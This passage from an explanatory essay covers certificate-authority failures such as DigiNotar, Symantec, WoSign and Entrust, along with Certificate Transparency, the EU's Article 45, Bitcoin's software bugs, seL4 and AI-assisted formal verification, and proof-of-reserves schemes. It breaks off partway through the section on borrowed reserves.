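On 1 November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The certification covered "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority must check the buyer's identity more thoroughly. It was valid for three years, subject to yearly audits. The latest audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. An earlier report by PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) had cautioned that errors or fraud could go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold in later periods.

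After the scandal, Stephen Schultze asked on a public mailing list whether Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would keep accepting the firm's audits. In the discussion that followed (Schultze, 2011, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*), Jean-Marc Desperrier offered three explanations: the audit criteria might have overlooked major weaknesses, DigiNotar might have hidden things from the auditors, or the auditors might have done a bad job.

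The first explanation isn't enough by itself, because the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, found that DigiNotar had broken one of the standard's own requirements, on limiting access and separating staff roles. DigiNotar's bankruptcy receiver objected that the audits had never criticised the single Windows domain or the missing central log. OPTA replied in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's failure to criticise a security measure doesn't prove that the measure is adequate. DigiNotar may have hidden something from the auditors or changed it after the audits, but there are also signs that the audits were shallow. The Dutch interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), called for auditors to examine the computer systems as well as the management procedures. Dirkx adds that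 auditors never came unannounced and that the government's supervisors paid little attention to how thorough the audits were.

Those supervisors relied heavily on the auditor. OPTA usually requested the annual audit report around August and had not yet requested the one from March. Dutch law presumed that a provider of signature certificates was complying with the rules if it had a valid audit certificate. OPTA had no authority over ordinary web certificates, the kind the attackers used against Google, because no law regulated them.

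DigiNotar had chosen and paid its own auditor. CERT.at (2011), the Austrian computer emergency team, compared this to the arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the banking crisis, and argued that an audit is inherently doubtful when the audited company orders it and needs a good result. Smart-contract auditors have the same conflict of interest, which accreditation and a written standard did not remove for certificate authorities.

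In the Mozilla discussion, Lucas Adamski suggested penalizing auditors when an attacker broke into an authority they had passed. Mozilla would reject the auditor's reports for six months after the first case, twelve months after the second, and permanently after the third. This would give auditors a reason to check more thoroughly, but it would also punish a careful auditor whose client had lied to it.

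### The attack on Comodo

Earlier the same year, in March 2011, an intruder had obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger authority than DigiNotar. Fox-IT found the same "fingerprint", a signature in one of the intruder's scripts, after both attacks. SecurityWeek reported that the self-proclaimed hacker who took credit for both boasted of still having access to Comodo's resellers, the companies that sell its certificates to the public. If a reseller can also approve requests, a thief with its password can obtain certificates without attacking the authority itself, so resellers have to be secure as well as the authorities on the browser's list.

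Browser makers kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities. Its size may have helped, but the attack on it was also far less serious than the one on DigiNotar, so the comparison doesn't show whether large authorities were treated more leniently.

### Who pays and who bears the risk

A website's owner buys the certificate, but its visitors suffer if the authority is careless. The people in Iran whose email the attackers intercepted had no contract with DigiNotar, and most had probably never heard of it. Serrano and colleagues call this a possible moral hazard, in which the party that decides how much risk to take doesn't bear the resulting harm.

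Site owners have little reason to pay for better security. They can't easily see how well an authority protects its servers, and visitors see the same padlock whichever authority the owner chose. Even a well-informed owner gains little from choosing a careful authority, as the example of 100 authorities illustrates. An authority that spends heavily on guards, staff and identity checks therefore has higher costs than its competitors and little extra to sell. It also loses sales whenever it turns down a suspicious request.

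A browser maker can punish a careless authority by removing it, but visitors to every site that uses its certificates will then see security warnings. DigiNotar was a fairly small company, yet the Dutch government needed an extra week to cope with its removal. Removing an authority that serves a large part of the web would disrupt far more sites, and users might switch to a browser that still opened them. A large authority can therefore expect more patience than a small one. Browser makers did later force out some much larger authorities, after public certificate logs made misconduct easier to prove.

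### Evidence from more than 1,300 incidents

DigiNotar was an extreme case, so it can't show how authorities usually fail. Serrano and colleagues collected over 1,300 problems with certificates and studied 379 of them in detail. For each of the 379, they recorded the type of failure, its cause, its date, the authority responsible and whether that authority had disclosed it. They preferred reading individual cases to automated scanning because a scan can mistake an unusual but legitimate certificate for a violation.

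The study found several authorities whose business models put selling certificates ahead of following the rules. Some authorities backdated certificates, failed to verify who was asking for one, or issued certificates that customers could use to intercept other people's traffic. Browser makers had stopped trusting some of the authorities that repeatedly broke the rules, but still trusted others. The study also criticised the browser makers, because a few companies have great power over who may issue certificates and sometimes have conflicts of interest.

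The study supports the economic argument better than a single scandal could, since many of these failures involved no criminals. Backdating a certificate, for example, is a business decision by the authority. But the study covers only incidents that became public, so it can't show what share of certificates or authorities were bad. An authority with many recorded incidents may be careless, or it may just be large, closely watched or unusually honest about its mistakes. Serrano and colleagues also cite research that used an automated checking tool and found that errors in new certificates had fallen sharply, although some small authorities still made them at an alarming rate.

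### Genuine signatures on false certificates

The signatures on the 531 DigiNotar certificates were mathematically genuine, and browsers verified them correctly. There is no sign that anyone broke an encryption method or worked out a private key. A signature proves that somebody used the authority's key, but users wanted to know that they had reached Google. DigiNotar's staff, its auditors and its supervisors were responsible for covering this difference, called a specification gap, and all of them failed.

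Cryptography in practice also depends on software, which has been less reliable than the mathematics. Serrano and colleagues mention "goto fail", a bug in Apple's software that broke one of the checks behind the padlock. Some of DigiNotar's trouble also came from following the standard of the time, which required its server to answer "good" about certificates it had no record of issuing. On 1 September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set the server to treat every unknown certificate as revoked. Had it done so in July, the server would have reported the Google certificate as revoked to browsers that checked, from the first day of the attack.

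Fox-IT also recommended that certificate authorities keep their logs on a separate machine, behind a gateway that only lets data in. An intruder could then add misleading entries but not erase the true ones. Such a log would have helped investigators work out which certificates DigiNotar had really issued. But only DigiNotar would have held it, and the company had already kept quiet for six weeks about what it knew.

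## Public certificate logs and the browser makers that enforce them

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers devised after the DigiNotar break-in, records each certificate in public logs that several organisations run and anyone can read. These logs have since helped drive some large certificate authorities out of the business. In each case, though, employees of the browser makers had to decide what the evidence meant and how to respond.

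### From submission to alarm

A new certificate normally goes through these steps:

1. The certificate authority prepares a precertificate. According to the Certificate Transparency project's own guide, it contains everything the final certificate will, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a dated promise to add the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
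3. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and hands it to the website's owner.
4. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps along with the authority's signature. Many browsers want promises from at least two logs, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains.
5. Services called monitors download everything in the logs and alert site owners when a certificate for their name appears.

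A log first issues a promise to add a certificate, because adding the entry takes time. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that without that promise, if a log published one batch a day, every new certificate would have to wait for the next batch.

Logging can reveal a false certificate, but it doesn't prevent an authority from issuing one. If a thief tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for a bank, most browsers will refuse it unless it is logged, and logging it lets the bank see it. The thief can still use it for a while, though. They could get the certificate at 9:00, log it at 9:01 and start intercepting customers' traffic at 9:02, and the bank might not hear from its monitor until that evening. The bank would then have to persuade the authority to revoke the certificate.

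### A tree of four certificates

The people who run a log could be dishonest too, so the design lets outsiders check them. A log arranges its entries in a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree). Here is one with four certificates, A to D:

```
              root
            /      \
          ab        cd
         /  \      /  \
        a    b    c    d
        |    |    |    |
        A    B    C    D
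```

The letter *a* stands for the hash of certificate A, *ab* is the hash of *a* and *b* joined, and the root is the hash of *ab* and *cd*. Changing any certificate would therefore change the root, which the log signs and publishes.

Suppose a site owner wants proof that certificate C is in the log. The log sends two hashes, *d* and *ab*, and the owner does the rest:

1. Hash certificate C to get *c*.
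2. Hash *c* with *d* to get *cd*.
3. Hash *ab* with *cd*, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, C is in the tree. The owner didn't need to see the other three certificates. Each level of the tree halves the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a million certificates needs only about 20 hashes.

A second proof shows that nobody has altered the earlier entries. Say a monitor saved the root, *ab*, when the log held only A and B. The log now has four entries and a new root, and it sends the monitor *cd*. The monitor hashes its saved *ab* with *cd* and should get the new root. If the log's operator had swapped A for another certificate, the left half of the tree would have a different hash. To hide the swap, the operator would need a substitute for *cd* that still produced the new root when hashed with *ab*, and nobody has a practical way to find one. The IETF standard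 *RFC 6962* specifies both proofs.

These proofs don't stop a log operator from keeping two trees and showing one to a victim and the other to everyone else. Each tree would pass the checks separately, so only people who compared roots would notice. A log could also issue a timestamp and never add the certificate. In a draft of the standard, Ben Laurie, whose team at Google created the system, noted that anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand the proof of inclusion, and that failure to supply it is evidence of the log's misconduct. This check works only if someone requests the proof. Browser makers decide which logs to accept, so they supervise logs as well as certificate authorities.

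### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that nobody at Google had requested. Google found it in the logs, which Chrome had required for extended-validation certificates since that January, according to Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015). The precertificate was valid for one day, and Symantec said it came from an internal test.

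Symantec then disclosed 23 such test certificates, which covered five organisations. Google's staff spent a few minutes with the logs and found several more. Symantec looked again, and on 12 October it announced another 164, for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) called it obviously concerning that an authority couldn't measure its own problem even after an audit. Google's first penalty was more transparency: from 1 June 2016, Symantec would have to log all its new certificates. (Chrome extended this rule to every authority in 2018.)

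In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, found more than 100 further certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*. The logs couldn't show how this had happened. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public case file, reconstructed it from audit reports and Symantec's written answers. Symantec had let four outside companies issue certificates in its name. Employees of one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed its audit to save money, which Symantec failed to notice, and another partner had been using an unlicensed auditor. Symantec replied that it had supervised its partners mainly through their audits, but Mozilla's reviewer thought this claim of oversight "rings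 fairly hollow".

In a proposal to Chrome's developers that March, Google wrote that the number of bad certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, but Mozilla's file gives 127 as the number of confirmed cases. The 30,000 seems to be roughly every certificate the four partners had issued. Most of these were probably harmless, but the records were too poor for anyone to be sure.

Google couldn't simply remove Symantec, which had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates at the start of 2015. It first proposed that Chrome cut the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to 9 over six releases. Developers complained that they couldn't work out when their sites would break. Google's final plan, *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), had two main deadlines, in April and October 2018. Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business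 to DigiCert*, considered it significantly milder than the original. By then Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

### WoSign's backdated certificates

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, got into trouble over SHA-1, an old hash function. SHA-1 had become unsafe, so from 1 January 2016 industry rules banned new certificates that used it. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date inside each certificate, but the issuing authority writes that date.

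Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports that WoSign had 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff normally issued this type by hand on working days, and the issuance times showed a lunch break, but these 62 were spread over the full 24 hours. Six contained log timestamps 10 to 28 days later than the date WoSign had written. In the hundreds of other WoSign certificates with such timestamps, the gap never exceeded 51 hours.

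So the logs proved that six certificates were backdated, and the investigators inferred the rest from patterns. WoSign at first acknowledged only those six and two others that an outside researcher had obtained, and blamed a software bug. It later admitted to backdating 64, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group.

The inquiry into StartCom, an Israeli authority, took even more detective work. Company documents showed that WoSign had secretly bought all of StartCom in November 2015, although Mozilla's rules required it to disclose the sale. WoSign maintained that the two businesses were separate. But StartCom's serial numbers had begun to show a peculiarity found in WoSign's, and its quiet days had moved from the Israeli weekend to Saturday and Sunday. A StartCom certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, was also suspicious. It was dated 20 December 2015, when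 StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade, yet it first appeared in a log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's old certificate expired. Mozilla described an innocent explanation and a guilty one and judged the guilty one more plausible. That looks right, but Mozilla had to weigh circumstantial evidence, as a court might.

Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, says the investigation began on 17 August, when the software company GitHub reported an unauthorised certificate for one of its domains. Google and Mozilla refused WoSign and StartCom certificates issued after 21 October, about nine weeks after that report. Symantec, by comparison, could keep issuing from its old systems for more than ten months after the 2017 discovery. Symantec's size surely helped it, but WoSign had also lied, and Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016)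 gives the level of deception as the reason for Mozilla's decision.

Mozilla's sanction had a weakness, because Firefox would apply the cut-off by reading each certificate's start date, the field WoSign had been falsifying. Mozilla therefore threatened to remove both authorities immediately and permanently if anyone found more backdating. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of the problems. This ban was harsher than the graduated penalties for auditors that Lucas Adamski had suggested in 2011.

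### Entrust's broken promises

Most of a root programme's work is more routine than this. Among the incidents open at some point between October 2023 and February 2024, Mozilla (2024) counted 19 involving wrongly issued certificates of the types that require more thorough checks, 15 involving email certificates and 9 involving late revocations. Entrust lost its place through routine incidents like these.

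In March 2024 Entrust learned that about 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. Entrust argued that the omission harmed nobody's security, kept issuing the faulty certificates and proposed changing the rule. After protests on Mozilla's public forum, it agreed to revoke them. The rules allowed five days for revocation, but by 1 May Entrust had revoked 55%, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*. The same list includes a series of late reports and other missed deadlines.

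In a letter that month, Mozilla called the original mistakes relatively minor and objected mainly to Entrust's handling of them. After a similar episode in 2020, Entrust had promised to revoke on time and help its customers automate, but a commenter pointed out that it was charging them extra for automation. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced Google's decision in June. Chrome's policy requires an authority to bring users more value than risk, and after six years of compliance failures Google no longer thought that Entrust did.

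Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had no security implications, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. He had a point, since nobody had shown that any user was harmed. Another authority, Let's Encrypt, missed a revocation deadline in 2020 with more than a million certificates outstanding, and stayed on the browsers' lists. But Let's Encrypt revoked 1.7 million on time and, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*, handled much of the incident well. Google's decision was a prediction about how Entrust would behave in a real emergency. The logs could provide a list of certificates to inform that prediction, but Google had to judge the company's management itself.

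The logs made the penalty fairer. Chrome refused only Entrust certificates with log timestamps after 11 November 2024, so earlier ones kept working until they expired. Entrust couldn't have evaded the cut-off by backdating certificates, as WoSign might have, because it didn't write the timestamps. Apple and Mozilla set similar cut-offs for later that month, according to DigiCert, a competitor that was trying to win Entrust's customers.

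### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. An impostor who had one of these certificates and controlled a victim's connection might have been able to read which sites the victim looked up and send false answers.

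All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Zhang (2025) reported them to Mozilla's mailing list in *Incident Report* on 3 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued and while three were still valid. Someone had posted about the matter on the forum Hacker News two days earlier, and Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private reports between the two posts.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs logs itself and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about this problem. By its own account it failed three times. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that name a numerical address. It had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. It also hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy.

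Fina said that it had made the certificates for internal tests, that somebody had typed the wrong address, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify that the keys had been destroyed but found no sign of an attack. Fina revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and several others within minutes, but then went on issuing new ones.

Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software didn't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's did. Unlike most browsers, most software that looks up addresses doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina's would have worked there even if it hadn't logged them. Cloudflare called the detection lucky.

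### Shorter lifetimes

If nobody notices a false certificate, the expiry date is the only protection left. Google gave this reason for its nine-month limit on Symantec certificates in 2017, and browser makers have pushed for shorter lifetimes for years. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers vote on common rules, adopted a timetable that Apple had proposed. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

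Fina's certificates lasted a year. Three were still valid in September 2025, but under a 47-day limit only the newest would have worked on the day of Zhang's report. Site owners can't keep replacing certificates by hand every few weeks, so the timetable also forces them to automate. Automation would make it much easier for an authority to revoke thousands of certificates within five days, though the burden of the change falls on organisations with old equipment.

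Shorter lifetimes also mean more certificates to log. New signatures designed to withstand quantum computers add to the volume of data, since a common type takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for today's smallest, and every certificate comes with several. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard from July, would make logging part of issuing a certificate. The browser would get a short proof that the certificate is in a tree instead of separately signed promises to log it. This would partly close the gap between a promise to log a certificate and proof that it was logged, but site owners would still have to check the entries.

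### Who oversees the browser makers?

Through their root programmes, browser makers now do several of a regulator's jobs. They help set the rules, check compliance, judge unforeseen cases and punish violators. They are still removing authorities. In 2025 Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again over a pattern of poor compliance. An authority that loses its place can reapply, but nobody compensates the site owners who have to buy new certificates. In the public debate over Symantec, a former StartCom customer complained that Google had wrecked innocent people's websites to punish a lie about company ownership, and another participant replied that the customer should blame the authority.

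No statute gave these authorities a right to a hearing before a browser maker dropped them. Mozilla comes fairly close to offering one. It publishes its evidence and invites comments. It also let WoSign propose a remedy before deciding, and Markham (2017) gave this as a reason to do the same for Symantec. But Markham both led the WoSign investigation and signed the proposed penalty, and another Mozilla official made the final decision. Ayer noted in *What Will Happen to WoSign?* that Mozilla and Google discuss authorities more openly than other browser makers do. Google observed in 2017 that Apple and Microsoft said nothing publicly before acting. Apple also has no public tracker for its list of approved logs. When certificates that relied on two new DigiCert logs failed on Apple devices, *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* could only guess at the reason.

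Google also has its own interests, because it makes the most popular browser, runs logs and owns a certificate authority. In 2017 Google and Apple each operated an authority beneath one of Symantec's roots, and by that April they were the only outside companies left in that programme. Google helped write the plan to penalise Symantec, and the final version exempted independently run and audited authorities, including Google's. The exemption was sensible, since Symantec's failures hadn't affected those authorities.

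Competition restrains browser makers to some extent, because users tend to blame the browser if it is the only one to reject an authority, as Google warned in its 2017 proposal. But competition does little to help a small authority that a browser maker has treated unfairly.

### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union responded by using public law to constrain the browser makers. Article 45 of its electronic identity regulation, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates and show users the verified identity in them. Authorities supervised by a member state issue these certificates.

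Supporters, including the European Commission and many European certificate authorities, argued that a few mostly American companies shouldn't decide alone which European businesses may vouch for websites. A qualified authority undergoes regular audits, is legally liable for damage it causes, and answers to a public body, whose decisions the authority can challenge in court. Supporters also wanted people to see who is behind a site. The main browsers used to display company names prominently for extended-validation certificates but stopped around 2019, partly because users rarely noticed the names.

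Several hundred security researchers opposed the near-final text in an open letter in November 2023, and Mozilla campaigned against it. They feared that browsers would have to trust any authority approved by one of the 27 governments, for any site in the world. A government that controlled such an authority could then intercept the traffic of people in other countries. The text also appeared to stop browsers from demanding more than EU rules did, so they might have been unable to require logging. National supervision offered little reassurance, because DigiNotar had also been a supervised provider.

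The final regulation included some concessions. Browser makers remain free to protect domain authentication and encryption with the technology they think best, according to a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding like an article. Article 45a lets them take precautionary measures if they have substantiated concerns about a breach of security or loss of integrity in specific certificates. They must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

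That procedure would probably cope with another DigiNotar, because a browser maker could block the authority first and explain afterwards. It would work much less well in a case like Entrust's, where Google could cite years of broken promises but no breach, and a supervisor might reasonably ask for more. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one worries more about a careless authority remaining trusted or about a private company being able to ruin an authority based on a prediction.

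The supporters have the stronger argument on accountability, and the critics on speed and the risk of adding 27 separate points of failure. A technical compromise may give both sides most of what they want. A European standard allows a website to use two certificates. An ordinary one, issued by an authority that the browser maker has approved, secures the connection, and a qualified one only identifies the site's owner to the user. If browser makers adopt that design, a supervisor could overrule them on the owner's name that the browser displays, but not on which key encrypts the traffic.

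## Guarantees that needed little oversight, and the point where each stopped

Certificate logs work only because browser makers act on what people find in them. Some other technical guarantees have needed much less oversight. Bitcoin has kept a payment ledger since 2009 without a bank, and machine-checked proofs have kept bugs out of the core of an operating system for about as long. The proofs of reserves that crypto exchanges offer their customers and an encrypted election that cryptographers held in 2025 were less successful, though the mathematics worked in both.

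### Bitcoin's ledger

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could try to pay two people with the same one. Banks prevent this "double spending" by keeping the accounts, and central banks decide how much money to issue. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, gave both jobs to rules that thousands of computers, called nodes, each apply for themselves. A node accepts a payment only if:

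1. the owner of the coins has signed it;
2. the coins are on the ledger and nobody has spent them yet;
3. the payment doesn't give out more coins than it takes in.

A Bitcoin miner who adds a block may create a fixed number of new coins. That number halves about every four years, so the total can never pass 21 million. If a miner breaks any of these rules, the nodes discard the block and the miner has wasted the electricity used to produce it.

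The nodes also have to agree on which of two conflicting payments came first. Miners add blocks by doing computation, and nodes follow the valid chain that took the most computation to build. To take back a payment, a cheat must build a replacement chain that overtakes the real one. With 10% of the computing power and six blocks to make up, the cheat's chance of ever succeeding is (0.1/0.9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000. With 40% it is (0.4/0.6)⁶, or nearly 9%, and with more than half the cheat will eventually succeed. The protection against double spending therefore depends on nobody controlling most of the mining. The limit on new coins doesn't depend on this, because nodes reject any block that creates too many coins, however much computation went into it.

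Both protections also depend on the software applying the rules correctly, which it failed to do twice. The first bug was an overflow. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a sum that doesn't fit can wrap round and come out negative. Suppose there is room only for numbers from −128 to 127, and somebody with 5 coins writes a payment of 127 coins to each of two addresses. The total should be 254, but the computer gets −2. Because 5 is more than −2, it approves the payment.

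In August 2010 somebody exploited an overflow bug in Bitcoin to spend half a bitcoin and pay about 92.2 billion bitcoins to each of two addresses. This created nearly 9,000 times as many coins as should ever exist. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) rules out an accident, because the sender had to build the transaction by hand with amounts close to the largest the software could store.

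Nakamoto told users not to trust any transaction from that block onward, and within about five hours of the discovery released a version of the software that rejected such payments. Miners who installed it built a new chain without the bad transaction. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, this chain overtook the old one at block 74,691, which was 53 blocks after the problem began. The new chain was also valid under the old rules and had more computation behind it, so nodes that hadn't upgraded switched to it too, and the 184 billion coins ceased to exist.

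If whatever the code permits is final, those coins were legitimate and the developers should not have removed them. The case was still easy, much easier than The DAO's, because everybody who used Bitcoin already accepted the limit of 21 million coins and the code had failed to enforce it. But as Bitcoin Institute points out, people installed the patch without checking it themselves because they trusted Nakamoto.

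The second bug came long after Nakamoto had left. In late 2016 the developer Matt Corallo proposed that Bitcoin Core, the most widely used version of the software, drop a slow check that no payment listed the same coins twice. The bug's discoverer, quoted by CryptoSlate, said the change saved 600 microseconds in validating a block. Another check still caught the error, but only by crashing the program. A later redesign weakened that check too, so that it confirmed only that the coins were on record, not that they were unspent. From then on, a miner could have spent the same coins twice in one payment, creating money from nothing.

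Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) describes the developers' response almost minute by minute. At 14:57 on 17 September 2018, someone reported the crash, apparently unaware of the inflation bug. Corallo himself spotted that bug less than three hours later. The developers decided to announce only the crash, which gave people a reason to upgrade without revealing the inflation bug to thieves. They privately contacted a mining company, Slush Pool, which was running the fix more than an hour before it became public. Another developer, Greg Maxwell, timestamped the hash of a test that demonstrated the inflation bug, so that the team could later prove it had known about the bug without revealing it in the meantime.

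The secret lasted three days, until a post on a public forum revealed it. By then more than half of the mining power had upgraded. Nobody ever exploited the bug on the real network, but somebody did on the test network, where coins have no value. Bitcoin Optech reports that old nodes there accepted the double spending and got stuck on the wrong chain until their owners repaired them by hand.

The bug had been in the software for well over a year, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Details*. For part of that time, the limit on Bitcoin's supply depended on no dishonest person finding it. When an honest person did, a handful of developers decided whom to tell and what to withhold, although Bitcoin's rules gave them no such role. They probably decided well.

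Bitcoin has nevertheless replaced the bank as record keeper, and the central bank as issuer of money, more completely than any other project in this history has replaced an institution. But it doesn't provide a bank's protection against fraud, because a thief with a stolen key satisfies all three rules above.

### Proofs that software has no bugs

Better checking could have caught both of these bugs, but ordinary testing and smart-contract audits can't show that no others remain. Formal verification can, at least for a precise definition of "bug". People write a specification, which is a mathematical description of what the program should do, and a proof that the program can never do anything else. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof. For The DAO, a useful specification would have required, among other things, that no member ever receive more than their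 recorded balance. The re-entrancy bug would have made it impossible to prove this about the fund's code.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. In a car, a kernel bug might let someone who had hacked the music player interfere with the brakes. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. Further proofs, which cover only some processors and settings, extend this to the machine code that actually runs and show that one program cannot change another's data, read its secrets or block its access to resources without permission.

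According to the seL4 project, nobody has since found a case in which the verified code, about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. But the project's developers have found small defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proofs left out, including the startup code and assumptions about the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns C into machine code). Because the same people worked on both, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as software engineering gets, and it strongly suggests that the proofs, rather than unusually careful developers, made the difference.

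seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where trouble could still come from. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and hardware that works as its makers describe. They assume that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The proof about secrets leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long another one takes to respond. Whoever sets up the system can also undo the protection by giving two supposedly separate programs permission to write to each other's memory.

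The developers still run hundreds of tests after each change to the code. Some of these test the specification, because a proof can't show whether they specified what they wanted. Within its limits, the proof replaces the outside expert who reads the code line by line, but people still have to decide what "correct" means and whether its assumptions hold in a particular car or aircraft.

Until recently, hardly anyone could afford this. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Then, in October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs rely on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)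 describes the method as turning tests into proofs. It went roughly like this:

1. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes.
2. The researchers restated what each test was looking for as a theorem: for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
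3. Claude wrote the proof, and first repaired the library if it found a bug.
4. A proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected the result.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in the widely used library libexpat.

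The proofs run to about 180 million lines, which nobody will ever read. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had already explained why that needn't matter. Even if an AI model writes nonsense, the checker will reject any invalid proof, and the checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. People do still have to read the theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

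The library theorems are narrow. They mostly rule out crashes, so an image library that turned every photograph black would pass unless the original test happened to check the picture. They cover only the tested entry points and programs that do one thing at a time. They also apply to RISC-V machine code running on a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors, which have different machine code, so the proofs don't carry over directly. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof about a complete x86 program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind and concedes that x86 is notably harder to model.

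An experiment on lean-zip, a verified compression tool, produced the same pattern as seL4. The tool's main theorem is that compressing a file of under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blog kirancodes describes setting a Claude agent to attack lean-zip over a weekend, with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that lean-zip runs on. That flaw affected every version of Lean released so far.

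### Proof of reserves

A crypto exchange holds coins that it owes to its customers, much as a bank owes money to its depositors. In ordinary finance, auditors and supervisors check that such a firm can pay. Proof of reserves is an attempt to let customers check this themselves, and it has two parts.

The exchange first shows what it has, by signing a message with the private keys to its addresses. Anyone can look up the balances of those addresses on the blockchain. It then shows what it owes, using a hash tree like the ones in certificate logs, but with totals added. Here is the tree for an exchange with four customers:

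```
              100
            /     \
          30       70
         /  \     /  \
       10   20   30   40
      Ana  Ben Chloe  Dan
```

Each position also holds a hash, so the exchange can't alter a balance without changing the top of the tree, which it publishes. To check her 30 coins, Chloe needs only the entry next to hers and the entry for the left-hand pair:

1. She confirms that her own entry says 30.
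2. She combines it with Dan's entry of 40, which gives 70 and a new hash.
3. She combines that with the left-hand 30, which gives 100 and a final hash, and compares both with the published top.

If they match, and the exchange controls at least 100 coins, it looks solvent. In all four cases below, the coins it shows equal the total in the tree and it has no other assets, but it is insolvent in three of them.

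| Case | Coins shown | Total in the tree | Real debts | Real position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest exchange | 100 | 100 | 100 | Can pay everyone |
| It has lost 40 coins and borrows 40 for the day | 100 | 100 | 140 | 40 short |
| It has lost 40 coins and leaves Dan out | 60 | 60 | 100 | 40 short |
| It has lost 40 coins and adds an account with a balance of −40 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 40 short |

**Borrowed coins.** The exchange controls 100 coins when it signs, but 40 of them are borrowed, and it returns those the next morning. The loan doesn't appear in the tree because the lender isn't a customer. At 10% interest a year, borrowing 40 coins for one day costs about 0.01 of a coin. Frequent or unannounced checks would make this more expensive because the exchange would have to keep the loan for longer, at a cost of 4 coins for a whole year.

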